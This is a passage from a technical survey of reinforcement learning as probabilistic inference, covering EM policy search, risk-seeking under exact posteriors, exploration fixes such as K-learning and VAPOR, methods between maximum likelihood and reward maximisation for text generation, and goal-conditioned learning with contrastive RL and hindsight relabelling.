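The result of repeated training depends on whether the model on the right-hand side, the reference, is updated. A full M-step sets it to (0.46, 0.45, 0.09), and the next E-step tilts that distribution again. A's probability falls to 0.24, then 0.10, and is below 0.02 after five rounds, so repeated EM approaches the maximum expected reward at any temperature. If the reference stays fixed, the first posterior is the final answer. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) sorts existing methods by this choice. EM policy search updates the reference, which therefore only limits the size of each step. A fixed reference, such as a pretrained language model, shapes the final result. When the fixed reference is uniform, the KL term equals a constant minus the entropy of $q$, so the objective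 becomes reward plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With a uniform reference and $\rho = 1$, the three answers get probabilities 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42.

### From 1997 to the 2018 tutorial

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton made the connection to EM in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997). They studied an update that changes each probability in proportion to the payoff that follows it, and proved that, under certain conditions, it raises the mean reward even when the steps are large, because it is a form of EM. They treated the reward itself, rather than its exponential, as a probability, as in the $\log Q$ teacher.

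*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits Hagai Attias with introducing planning as inference in 2003. Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey (2006) then made the policy's parameters part of the probability model and fitted them with EM. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, would call that planning as learning, since inference normally keeps a model's parameters fixed. In 2007 Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal brought the idea to robot control as reward-weighted regression, which fits the controller to its own past actions using weights computed from the rewards.

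*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) adapted the scheme to neural networks, with $o$ interpreted as success at the task. The E-step reweights actions using a learned estimate of the action-value function, so it can use data from older policies. The M-step is supervised learning on the reweighted actions. A follow-up, *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), adds a prior to the M-step to keep the new policy near the old one. With this prior, the M-step doesn't fit $q$ as closely as it could, which EM allows as long as the bound increases.

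Levine's tutorial, which appeared the same year, collected work that several groups had done under different names and derived it all from the optimality variable. This work included Todorov's duality between control and estimation, Ziebart's maximum-entropy methods and Kappen's KL control.

### Conditioning on success assumes good luck

In the three-answer example the answer determines the reward, but in most reinforcement learning problems the reward also depends on chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The sure reward is better, because the gamble is worth 0.8 on average. If we start from a policy that picks each option half the time, set $\rho = 1$ and condition on $o = 1$, the sure option gets weight $e^1 = 2.72$. The gamble's weight is the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over its outcomes, $0.2\,e^4 +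 0.8\,e^0 = 11.72$. The posterior policy therefore gambles 81% of the time.

Conditioning on $o = 1$ changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as actions. If the agent gambled and the result was good, it probably won, so the posterior probability of winning is 0.93 instead of 0.2. This is a correct inference about the past, but as a plan it suits an agent that can influence its own luck. Levine describes the problem in almost these terms. Under the posterior, the agent can change the environment's behaviour, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true behaviour. In the gamble, the distorted odds raise the expected reward from 0.8 to 3.73 with a penalty of 1.27, for a net value of 2.46, or log 11.72.

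Over several steps, the exact calculation gives an action the value

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $V$ its value, and $\rho = 1$. One very good next state can dominate the average even if it is unlikely and the others are disastrous. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists risk-seeking policies as the result of exact inference in a random environment.

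Levine's repair fixes part of $q$. Write $P(s' \mid a)$ for the true probability of each outcome and let $q$ cover both the action and the outcome. The bound then contains the terms $\log P(s' \mid a) - \log q(s' \mid a)$. If $q$ has to use the true outcome probabilities, these terms cancel, leaving

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{\rho} - \mathrm{KL}(q(a) \,\|\, p(a)),$$

in which the reward is averaged over real outcomes. The gamble's weight is now the exponential of its average, $e^{0.8} = 2.23$, and the policy gambles 45% of the time. In the value formula, $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp V]$ becomes the ordinary average $\mathbb{E}[V]$.

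| Temperature $\rho$ | Probability of gambling, exact posterior | Probability of gambling, true odds held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.12 |

Lowering the temperature $\rho$ improves the repaired policy but worsens the exact one. At any temperature, the exact posterior gives the sure reward a probability of at most about 50.2%. When $\rho$ is large, the exact policy chooses almost at random, and when $\rho$ is small, it chooses as if the gamble were certain to win.

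The repair also changes the purpose of the bound. With hidden clusters, a gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is a defect. In the gamble, the repaired bound stays 1.07 below $\log p(o=1)$, and closing the gap would make the decisions worse, because always gambling is the policy that makes $o = 1$ most probable. Levine finds the departure from plain probabilistic modelling "a bit unsatisfying", but it has become standard. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), for instance, sets up the method with only the policy free in $q$. Luck also misleads a learner that imitates its real successes, since some of those were flukes.

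Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues look for the kind of inference that matches planning exactly. They write the usual kinds as one optimisation over $q$, in which all of them share the same expected score and differ only in which entropies they add. Ordinary posterior inference adds the entropy of the actions and of the next states. Searching for the single most probable path adds none. Planning needs the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, and nothing for the actions. The result is the best value of

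$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda R)\big]$$

over all policies, where $R$ is the total reward and $\lambda = 1/\rho$. Without the entropy of the actions, the policy stays decisive as $\lambda$ shrinks, and in the limit the expression is the ordinary expected reward. In the gamble, this planner takes the sure reward once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.14. The temperature in the exact posterior sets the randomness of the policy and its appetite for risk together, and this formulation separates them.

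They tested an approximate algorithm based on the idea on 5,000 small synthetic problems. It beat every other type of inference when the environment was very random, but exact versions of two standard types did better when the environment was nearly deterministic. On tasks from a 2011 planning competition, the algorithm clearly outperformed the strongest earlier method in the two domains with noticeable randomness. The other four domains were almost deterministic, so they provide little evidence about the main claim.

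*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) drops the optimality variable and puts a probability distribution on whole policies, with log-probability equal to expected return up to a constant. For the gamble, this gives 45%, as with fixed odds. The result differs from the maximum-entropy policy when an agent can return to the same choice. In Tolpin's example, stopping pays 1, while waiting pays nothing and brings the agent back to the choice with some probability. The entropy term rewards every random choice, so it favours waiting, which can lead to another one. If the probability of returning is 0.9, the maximum-entropy policy waits 78% of the time, while under Tolpin's distribution the agent waits 27% of the time whatever that probability is.

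### Uncertainty about the reward gets lost

Fixing the odds assumes that the agent knows both the odds and the rewards. A learner usually has to find these out, which may mean trying an action that looks bad. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that control as inference gives the learner no reason to try such an action, and they show this on a problem with a single unknown.

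The learner repeatedly chooses among $N$ actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either $+2$ every time or $-2$ every time, and the learner considers both equally likely. All the others give 0.999. The best strategy is to try action 2 once and then stick with whichever of the first two actions is better. A strategy's regret is the total reward it loses compared with always making the best choice. For the best strategy, the regret is 3 if action 2 is bad and 0 if it is good, so 1.5 on average.

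The inference approach weights each action by $\exp(\text{expected reward}/\rho)$. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, and every alternative has a reward of about 1. With ten actions and $\rho = 1$, the learner tries action 2 on 3.9% of rounds. At $\rho = 0.1$ it does so about once in 200,000 rounds. If action 2 is in fact the good one, each round before the learner first tries it adds at least 1 to the regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that the regret grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature $\rho$, which is so high that the choice is nearly uniform, and that it typically grows exponentially at other temperatures.

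| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Control as inference (soft Q-learning) | grows with the number of actions |

In Thompson sampling, the learner draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Half of the time it draws the world where action 2 gives a reward of 2, so it tries action 2 and learns which world is the true one.

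The error comes from averaging the reward before exponentiating it, which treats an action known to give a reward of 0 the same as one that gives $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability. The learner believes that action 2 is best with probability 0.5, but the "posterior" probability from the optimality variable is 0.039. Nobody observed that an action was optimal, so 0.039 is not the probability the learner should believe. O'Donoghue and colleagues say the probabilities in such a derivation act as "dummy variables".

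K-learning, their proposed repair, averages the exponential over the learner's beliefs instead. At $\rho = 1$ this gives action 2 a weight of $\tfrac12(e^2 + e^{-2}) = 3.76$, and the learner tries it on 13% of rounds. At $\rho = 0.1$ the learner tries it on more than 99.9% of rounds. The same average of exponentials made the exact posterior favour gambles, but it helps here because action 2's reward is fixed, so trying it once reveals the reward for good, whereas a gamble's outcome is drawn afresh each time.

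O'Donoghue and colleagues also used a grid in which an agent can reach a large reward only by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while Thompson sampling and K-learning scaled well. The same pattern held with small neural networks. They acknowledge that algorithms from the inference family can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

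### Replies to the exploration objection

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) accepts the objection but keeps the optimality variable, redefining it as the event that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. This event has a genuine probability under the learner's beliefs because the learner does not know which policy is best.

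Whether the best policy would reach a state matters, as their example shows. A learner walks along a chain of $L$ states, receiving a small negative reward at each step, towards a final reward that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It can leave the chain at any point without penalty. At each state, continuing is the best action with probability 0.5. A learner that applies those probabilities separately at each state needs on the order of $2^L$ episodes to see the end, about a million for a chain of 20. Soft Q-learning behaves the same way. But continuing and then leaving is never the best plan. If the best policy has continued this far, the final reward must be $+1$, so the learner should always carry on. A learner that does this reaches the end in two episodes on average.

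Computing these probabilities exactly is infeasible in most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them by optimising how often the learner visits each state and takes each action. If $\lambda(s,a)$ is that frequency, $\sigma$ the uncertainty about the reward and $\tau$ a temperature, each pair contributes

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}\right) - \tau\,\lambda\log\lambda,$$

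with $\tau$ set to the value that makes the contribution smallest, which is $\sigma/\sqrt{-2\log\lambda}$. Uncertainty thus earns a bonus, and the entropy term returns with a separate temperature for every state and action. Where the learner is certain, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are zero and the randomness disappears. In Levine's version, the user has to choose one temperature for everything.

The method, VAPOR, has regret provably within a factor of $\sqrt{L}$ of the lowest possible, up to constants and logarithms, where $L$ is the length of an episode. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks needed about half as many frames to reach the peak performance of the same agent without VAPOR, and about two thirds as many to reach that of the agent with an ordinary fixed entropy bonus.

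*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) adds a second yes-or-no variable for whether the learner is uncertain. If $u$ is the probability that it is, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the uncertainty about a state and action, the learner maximises $(1-u)\,r + u\,\mathcal{E}$ instead of the estimated reward $r$. When the uncertainty is greatest, $r$ has no effect. Ma and Lee argue that the more common approach of adding a bonus to $r$ can mislead the learner when the estimate is unreliable. They prove that their method has nearly the lowest possible regret in problems with finitely many states and actions.

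Whether the objection holds also depends on what the probability model includes. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) keeps an optimality variable for a bandit problem (a repeated choice among options) where each option's reward depends on a hidden state that changes over time. The model includes the learner's beliefs about these hidden states, so conditioning on future success gives more weight to the favourable states. As a result, the learner explores without an added bonus and, like K-learning, is optimistic under uncertainty.

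*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) addresses both luck and exploration in one objective. It starts from the entropy correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which removes the reliance on lucky outcomes, and adds terms that reward actions expected to reduce uncertainty. In three grid worlds, the full objective did better than versions lacking either part. The weight of information relative to reward still depends on the temperature $\rho$, as O'Donoghue's problem shows. Trying action 2 settles a question with two equally likely answers, so it gains $\ln 2 = 0.69$ in the same units as $r/\rho$. If a learner scored a single choice by expected reward divided by $\rho$ plus information gained, this gain would outweigh a reward shortfall of 1 at any $\rho$ above 1.44, but not at $\rho = 1$.

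*POETS* (2026) applies Thompson sampling to language models. It trains an ensemble of policies that share most of their computation, using about as much memory and computation as GRPO. Each policy represents one guess $\hat r$ about the reward and gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\hat r(y)/\rho)$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\rho$ is the temperature. To act, the learner picks a policy at random from the ensemble. In the problem with one unknown action, if there are ten actions, the reference is uniform and $\rho = 0.1$, a policy that guesses $+2$ for action 2 would choose it more than 99.9% of the time, so a low temperature no longer prevents exploration. The ensemble only approximates the learner's beliefs, and it explores well only if its members disagree about the rewards that are actually unknown.

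## Methods between copying examples and maximising reward

An observation can also be treated as a reward. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* that maximum likelihood is reward maximisation with an extreme reward. They placed several methods for training text generators between maximum likelihood and ordinary reinforcement learning. Their objective is the standard equation with its weights arranged differently.

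### The delta reward

For a training example $y^*$, the delta reward of an output $y$ is

$$R_\delta(y \mid y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Tan and colleagues maximise $\mathbb{E}_q[R] - a\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) + b\,H(q)$. Since the KL divergence contains an entropy of its own, this equals

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] + (a+b)\,H(q) + a\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta],$$

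so in the standard equation $\alpha = a + b$ and $\beta = a$. (Tan and colleagues write α and β for $a$ and $b$, so their α is the standard equation's β.) Maximum likelihood has $a$ close to 0 and $b = 1$, which means $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta \approx 0$. The teacher then gives $y^*$ probability 1, and the student step maximises $\log p_\theta(y^*)$.

The 1 in the definition could be any finite number, because normalising the teacher cancels it. The value of $\beta$ doesn't affect this teacher either, since an output whose reward is minus infinity gets zero probability however likely it is under the model. With the data score $\log d(y)$, by contrast, raising $\beta$ to 1 tilted the teacher towards outputs the model already favoured. The delta reward is defined separately for each example, which is strange for a reward, because the same answer is rated differently depending on which example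 training has drawn. In the data set of ten answers, A earns 1 on two examples and minus infinity on the other eight, and the ten teachers average to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at any $\beta$. The delta reward also works only through the teacher, because its average over the model's own outputs would be minus infinity for every model that ever departs from the example.

Tan and colleagues interpret this in terms of exploration. Sampling from the teacher takes almost no computation because it only means picking a training example, but the model never trains on anything outside the data.

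### Compounding error

A language model trained by maximum likelihood learns to predict each token from a correct prefix, but at test time the prefix consists of tokens the model wrote itself. Text generation researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It can make the model's errors compound, as they do in behavioural cloning.

Suppose a model errs with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps. If a mistake spoils only its own step, the model loses 0.1 steps on average. In the worst case, a mistake also spoils every later step, and the average loss is 4.9 steps. For 200 steps it is 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A cruder calculation assumes that each token is wrong with probability $e$, so a text of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, or 37% for $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this calculation to Yann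 LeCun and objects that it treats errors as independent, whereas a transformer takes its earlier output as input and can recover from a mistake.

How much the problem matters in practice seems to depend on the type of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that the effect may be small for text but finds a considerable drop in quality for audio tokens. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured how far generated market messages drift from real ones as a sequence gets longer. Post-training reduced the accumulated drift by 26%, but continued pretraining did not reduce it.

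Likelihood training can also go wrong on long sequences when the model cannot represent the true distribution. Its error can then be $H$ times the best achievable, where $H$ is the sequence length, even with unlimited data. When the model can represent the distribution, the error need not grow with $H$, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note from earlier theory in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. In their example, a model has a single parameter, which should be 0 for a common kind of prompt and 1 for a rare kind that occurs once in $H$ prompts. Getting the rare kind wrong would do little harm. But the log-likelihood adds up the loss over all $H$ tokens of the rare sequence, which cancels its rarity, so the best fit sets the parameter to 1 and gets the common kind wrong. Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that lowers the factor to about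 $\sqrt{H}$. They also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm restricted to the same class of models can do better in general.

### Data noising

The cheapest way to show a model imperfect prefixes is to damage the data at random. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, replaced each token of the history, with probability $\gamma$, by a blank or by a token drawn according to its frequency in the corpus. For a model that sees only one previous word, training on such data gives

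$$(1-\gamma)\,p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) + \gamma\, p(x_t),$$

which is a smoothing formula that older count-based language models used to cope with rare word pairs. The noise takes a few random draws per batch and nothing at test time. The best variant borrowed a more refined smoothing method. On a standard corpus of news text, it lowered the perplexity of a large model from 77.5 to 73.4, and on English–German translation it raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, from 24.6 to 26.0.

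Tan and colleagues turn noising into a reward by setting $f(y)$ to the log-probability that the noise changes $y^*$ into $y$. This would work for any way of perturbing data, so it explains little. It also doesn't quite describe what Xie and colleagues did. Xie and colleagues' simpler schemes corrupt the history but keep the original next word as the target, so the model learns to continue correctly after a wrong word. Under Tan and colleagues' reward, the corrupted word is itself a target, so the model learns to write random words at rate $\gamma$.

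### Reward-augmented maximum likelihood

Random replacement treats a near-synonym and a nonsense word alike. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, instead weight alternatives by a reward $r(y, y^*)$, such as minus the number of edits that separate $y$ from the correct output. They draw training targets from

$$q(y \mid y^*) = \frac{\exp(r(y,y^*)/\rho)}{Z}$$

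and fit the model to them by likelihood. In the standard equation this is $f = r$, $\alpha = \rho$ and $\beta \approx 0$. As $\rho$ goes to 0, only the original example remains.

The same distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, and the proof takes two lines. Substituting $\log q = r/\rho - \log Z$ into each KL divergence gives

$$\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = -\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r] + \rho H(p_\theta)\big) + \rho \log Z,$$

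$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta] - H(q).$$

$Z$ and $H(q)$ do not depend on the model, so minimising the reverse KL maximises reward plus entropy, and minimising the forward KL maximises the likelihood of samples from $q$. Both divergences are zero only when $p_\theta = q$.

The forward version averages over a distribution that never changes, so its samples can be prepared in advance, as in other data augmentation. The reverse version needs fresh samples from the model, as REINFORCE does. Norouzi and colleagues say this can double the time needed to compute a gradient, and a model with random initial parameters rarely produces samples with useful rewards.

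If the model cannot match $q$, the two directions of the KL divergence lead to different models. Suppose that the two-token answers AA and BB get a reward of 1, AB and BA get 0, and $\rho = 0.2$, so that $q$ gives AA and BB a probability of almost 50% each. Suppose also that the model must choose its two tokens independently. The best fit in the forward direction chooses each token at random, so half of its answers are wrong. The best fit in the reverse direction is right 98.6% of the time but nearly always gives the same answer. The choice of direction still arises when a small model learns from a larger one. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the reverse KL lets the small model ignore kinds of answer that it never samples.

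Sampling from $q$ is easy only for simple rewards. For edit distance, Norouzi and colleagues draw a number of edits and then a sequence that many edits away. The probability of each number of edits depends heavily on how many sequences lie at that distance. A string of 20 speech sounds from an inventory of 61 has about 2,500 neighbours at one edit, so the original is at least half as probable as all of these combined only if $\rho$ is below about 0.14. Norouzi and colleagues report that over 60% of such strings stay intact at $\rho = 0.6$, which their printed formula cannot produce, so they presumably rescaled the distance. For a reward like BLEU, *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) describes direct sampling as practically infeasible. The usual substitute is to draw from a simpler distribution and reweight the samples.

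On a speech recognition benchmark, the method lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 19.9%. The best temperature was 0.9, and at that setting nearly every training target contained mistakes. On English–French translation, the method raised BLEU from 36.50 to 36.91.

Dai and colleagues say that the method can alleviate exposure bias because the model trains on imperfect outputs. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, say it does not address the problem at all. The prefixes do contain mistakes, but the edit process introduces them independently of the mistakes the model makes, so any protection depends partly on chance.

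### Softmax policy gradient

Ding and Soricut include the model in the sampling distribution. They maximise $\log \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\exp r(y)]$, which equals the log-probability of the optimality variable at $\rho = 1$, up to a constant. The gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ under a teacher distribution proportional to $p_\theta(y)\exp(r(y))$, so $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

Sampling exactly from that teacher would require summing over every possible sentence. Ding and Soricut instead build the sentence one token at a time, multiplying each candidate token's probability by the exponential of the reward it adds immediately. This ignores the token's effect on later rewards, but the computation grows only in proportion to the sentence's length.

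The log-probabilities and the rewards are also on different scales, so combining them would require a carefully tuned weight. Ding and Soricut avoid the tuning by choosing each token using either the model alone or the reward alone, switching between the two at random. The model trains only on the tokens chosen by reward. In their example, the reference caption is "a man is sitting in the park", but the model writes "in" after "a man is". The next word with the best reward is then "the", although the reference has "in" at that position. Training on "the" teaches the model how to continue after it departs from the reference. If every token is chosen by reward, the method reduces to maximum likelihood.

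| Method | Experience function $f$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Source of the training sequences | Cost of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | delta reward | 1 | ≈ 0 | data set | none |
| Data noising | log-probability of the noise | 1 | ≈ 0 | data with random damage | negligible |
| Reward-augmented likelihood | task reward | $\rho$ | ≈ 0 | fixed distribution around each example | low for edit distance, high for BLEU |
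| Softmax policy gradient | task reward | 1 | 1 | model and reward together | one generated sequence per example |
| Policy gradient | log of the reward | 1 | 1 | model alone | many generated sequences, few of them good |

On headline writing, the softmax method scored 37.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human headlines, against 36.4 for reward-augmented likelihood and 35.2 for plain likelihood. The three methods ranked in the same order on image captioning. Policy gradient without variance reduction learned nothing useful from scratch and could not improve a model pretrained by likelihood.

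### Moving from one end to the other during training

Tan and colleagues proposed starting at the top of this table and moving down it during training. Adding the scores fails because the delta reward's value of minus infinity overrides the others. Their interpolation algorithm therefore picks one of three sources for each token: the training example, the task reward or the model. Early in training it nearly always picks the example, then it gradually shifts to the other two.

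They tested it on German–English translation, using a transformer trained from scratch on about 146,000 sentence pairs, and on news summarisation, using a smaller recurrent network. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Translation (BLEU) | Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Summarisation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 31.99 ± 0.17 | 36.11 ± 0.21 | 32.32 ± 0.19 |
| Reward-augmented likelihood | 32.51 ± 0.37 | 36.30 ± 0.04 | 32.49 ± 0.17 |
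| Scheduled sampling | 32.13 ± 0.14 | 36.59 ± 0.12 | 32.77 ± 0.17 |
| Interpolation | 33.35 ± 0.08 | 36.72 ± 0.29 | 32.95 ± 0.33 |

Scheduled sampling is an older method that randomly feeds the model its own predictions during likelihood training. The translation gain of 1.36 points over maximum likelihood is much larger than the spread between runs, but in summarisation the lead over scheduled sampling is smaller than the spread. The comparison is with the separate methods, so it does not show whether the gradual schedule helped or only the mixing did.

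The third test used three simulated robots that learn from demonstrations. It built on GAIL, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's, and the robot earns reward when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. In this test the expert's part has to come first in each run, because once the robot acts for itself it reaches states that the demonstration doesn't contain. Interpolation generally beat plain GAIL over 50 runs, mostly when there were only one or four demonstrations.

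### What current training keeps

Training on examples before maximising reward is still common, though usually in two separate stages and not as a gradual shift. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models trained to search and use tools, found that about half of the systems fine-tune on examples before reinforcement learning. Their developers report more stable early training and faster learning, but it is still unclear how long the first stage should last.

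Training on the model's own prefixes is also still used. It descends from DAgger, an imitation learning method in which the learner acts and an expert labels the situations it reaches. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes an answer and a stronger model supplies the target for every token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this to heavily compressed models. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a document-search model on queries that already contain its own wrong results. Both resemble Ding and Soricut's scheme, but replace the text-overlap reward with a stronger model or known correct documents.

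The delta reward has returned in a finite form. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write the likelihood gradient as an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

The gradient of supervised fine-tuning is a policy gradient with reward 1 for an exact match, 0 otherwise, and an extra weight of $1/p_\theta$, which becomes very large for examples to which the model assigns low probability. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to this weight. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability.

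This leaves the gradient of $p_\theta(y^*)$ instead of $\log p_\theta(y^*)$. In the three-answer example, the pushes on the scores of A, B and C shrink from (−0.50, +0.05, +0.45) to (−0.028, +0.015, +0.013), so C no longer gets nine times the push of B. The optimum also changes to the one the standard equation gives for data at $\beta = 1$, where the model always answers C. This may be desirable for a problem with one right answer, but the method no longer performs density estimation.

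Wu and colleagues used their method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, raising its average score on five benchmarks from 15.9 to 31.6, compared with 18.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. They sampled answers at temperature 1, where a model with a more concentrated output distribution makes fewer stray errors, so some of the gain may come from concentration alone. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cancels the weight only for tokens below a probability threshold, and scores the expert's answer in a group with answers from a stronger model and from the model being trained. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on most of the benchmarks tested, but with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on MATH, 46.5 to 44.8.

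## Learning to reach goals by imitating successes

The delta reward turned a training example into a target that the model has to match exactly. Many reinforcement learning tasks already have a target state, or goal, such as a box being at a certain spot on a table, and the learner earns reward for reaching it. With a suitable definition of that reward, the action-value function becomes a probability that a model can learn from recorded behaviour.

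### The value of an action as the probability of an outcome

A goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ receives the goal $g$ together with the current state $s$. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reward each action with the probability that the next state is the goal, scaled by $1-\gamma$:

$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s' = g \mid s, a).$$

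Averaging this probability over the states and actions that may occur at step $k$ gives the probability of being at the goal one step later. The action-value function is therefore

$$Q_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \geq 0} \gamma^k r_g(s_k, a_k)\Big] = \sum_{k \geq 0} (1-\gamma)\gamma^k\, P(s_{k+1} = g \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a).$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to one, so they are the probabilities of a random waiting time. $Q$ is the probability of finding the learner at the goal after such a wait, or a probability density if the states are continuous. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that reaches the goal on the third step and stays there has a $Q$ of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If it leaves immediately and never returns, $Q$ is 0.081.

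Learning this $Q$ requires no reward signal. A program picks a step in a recorded run, draws a waiting time, and records the state reached after that wait. These states are samples from the distribution that $Q$ describes, so a model can fit them by maximum likelihood.

The obvious alternative, a reward of 1 for being exactly at the goal, breaks down in continuous spaces. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, point out that if there is any randomness, the probability of hitting a single point is zero, so $Q$ is zero for every action. A density has no such problem, but it is hard to model when the states are, say, camera images. C-learning therefore trains a classifier to tell states that really followed an action from states drawn at random from the data. If the best possible classifier gives probability $C$ that $g$ followed the action, then

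$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g)$ is the overall frequency of $g$. A classifier output of 0.75 means that this action makes the goal three times as likely as usual. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, the action with the highest output also has the highest $Q$.

The 2022 method, contrastive RL, computes the classifier's score from two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the future state. On a simulated task of moving an object from one bin to another, it was the only method tested that succeeded when given exact positions. With camera images, its success rate stayed below 50%, but the other methods made no progress. *PRTS* (2026) still estimates $Q$ with contrastive RL.

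Density estimation estimates which future states a given policy will reach, but the learner also has to choose a policy. Choosing actions that make the goal more probable changes the distribution of future states, and so the density to estimate. The samples therefore still depend on the model, as they do in REINFORCE but not in maximum likelihood.

### A failed attempt as a correct example

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, although the shot would have scored had the net been further to the right. The paper's method stores each step of an attempt several times, once with the original goal and again with goals that the attempt did reach, and recalculates the reward each time. This is valid because the goal affects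 which actions the learner takes but not what those actions do. However, the learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that a different policy chose.

One test used a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the learner gets a reward of $-1$ at every step until the row matches a random target. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion states, so a learner would almost never see any reward but $-1$. The learner solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

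A simulated robot arm then had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The base algorithm failed at all three tasks, but with relabelling it solved them almost perfectly. Half of the lifting attempts began with the box already in the gripper. On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after training with noise added to the observed positions. Rewards based on the distance to the goal, which are meant to make learning easier, led to failure on every task, with or without relabelling.

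The best replacement goals were four or eight states from later in the same attempt. These are samples of the future, as density estimation requires, but Q-learning on relabelled data does not learn a density. In C-learning's tests, the Q-learning values should have added up to 1 over all goals, but they consistently added up to less. By matching the terms of the Q-learning and C-learning losses, Eysenbach and colleagues predicted that Q-learning would work best if a fraction $(1+\gamma)/2$ of the goals were random states and the rest were the state that came immediately next. For $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 95% random states. The best mixture in their experiment was almost exactly the predicted one, and a bad mixture did worse than a uniform guess. Relabelling is still in use, and *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adds variants that choose new goals according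 to the logical structure of the original goal.

### Deriving the reward from the goal

Instead of choosing a reward and noticing that $Q$ is a probability, one can start with the probability. Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, treat "the state at time $t+1$ is $g$" as an observation and the actions before it as hidden. The usual bound gives

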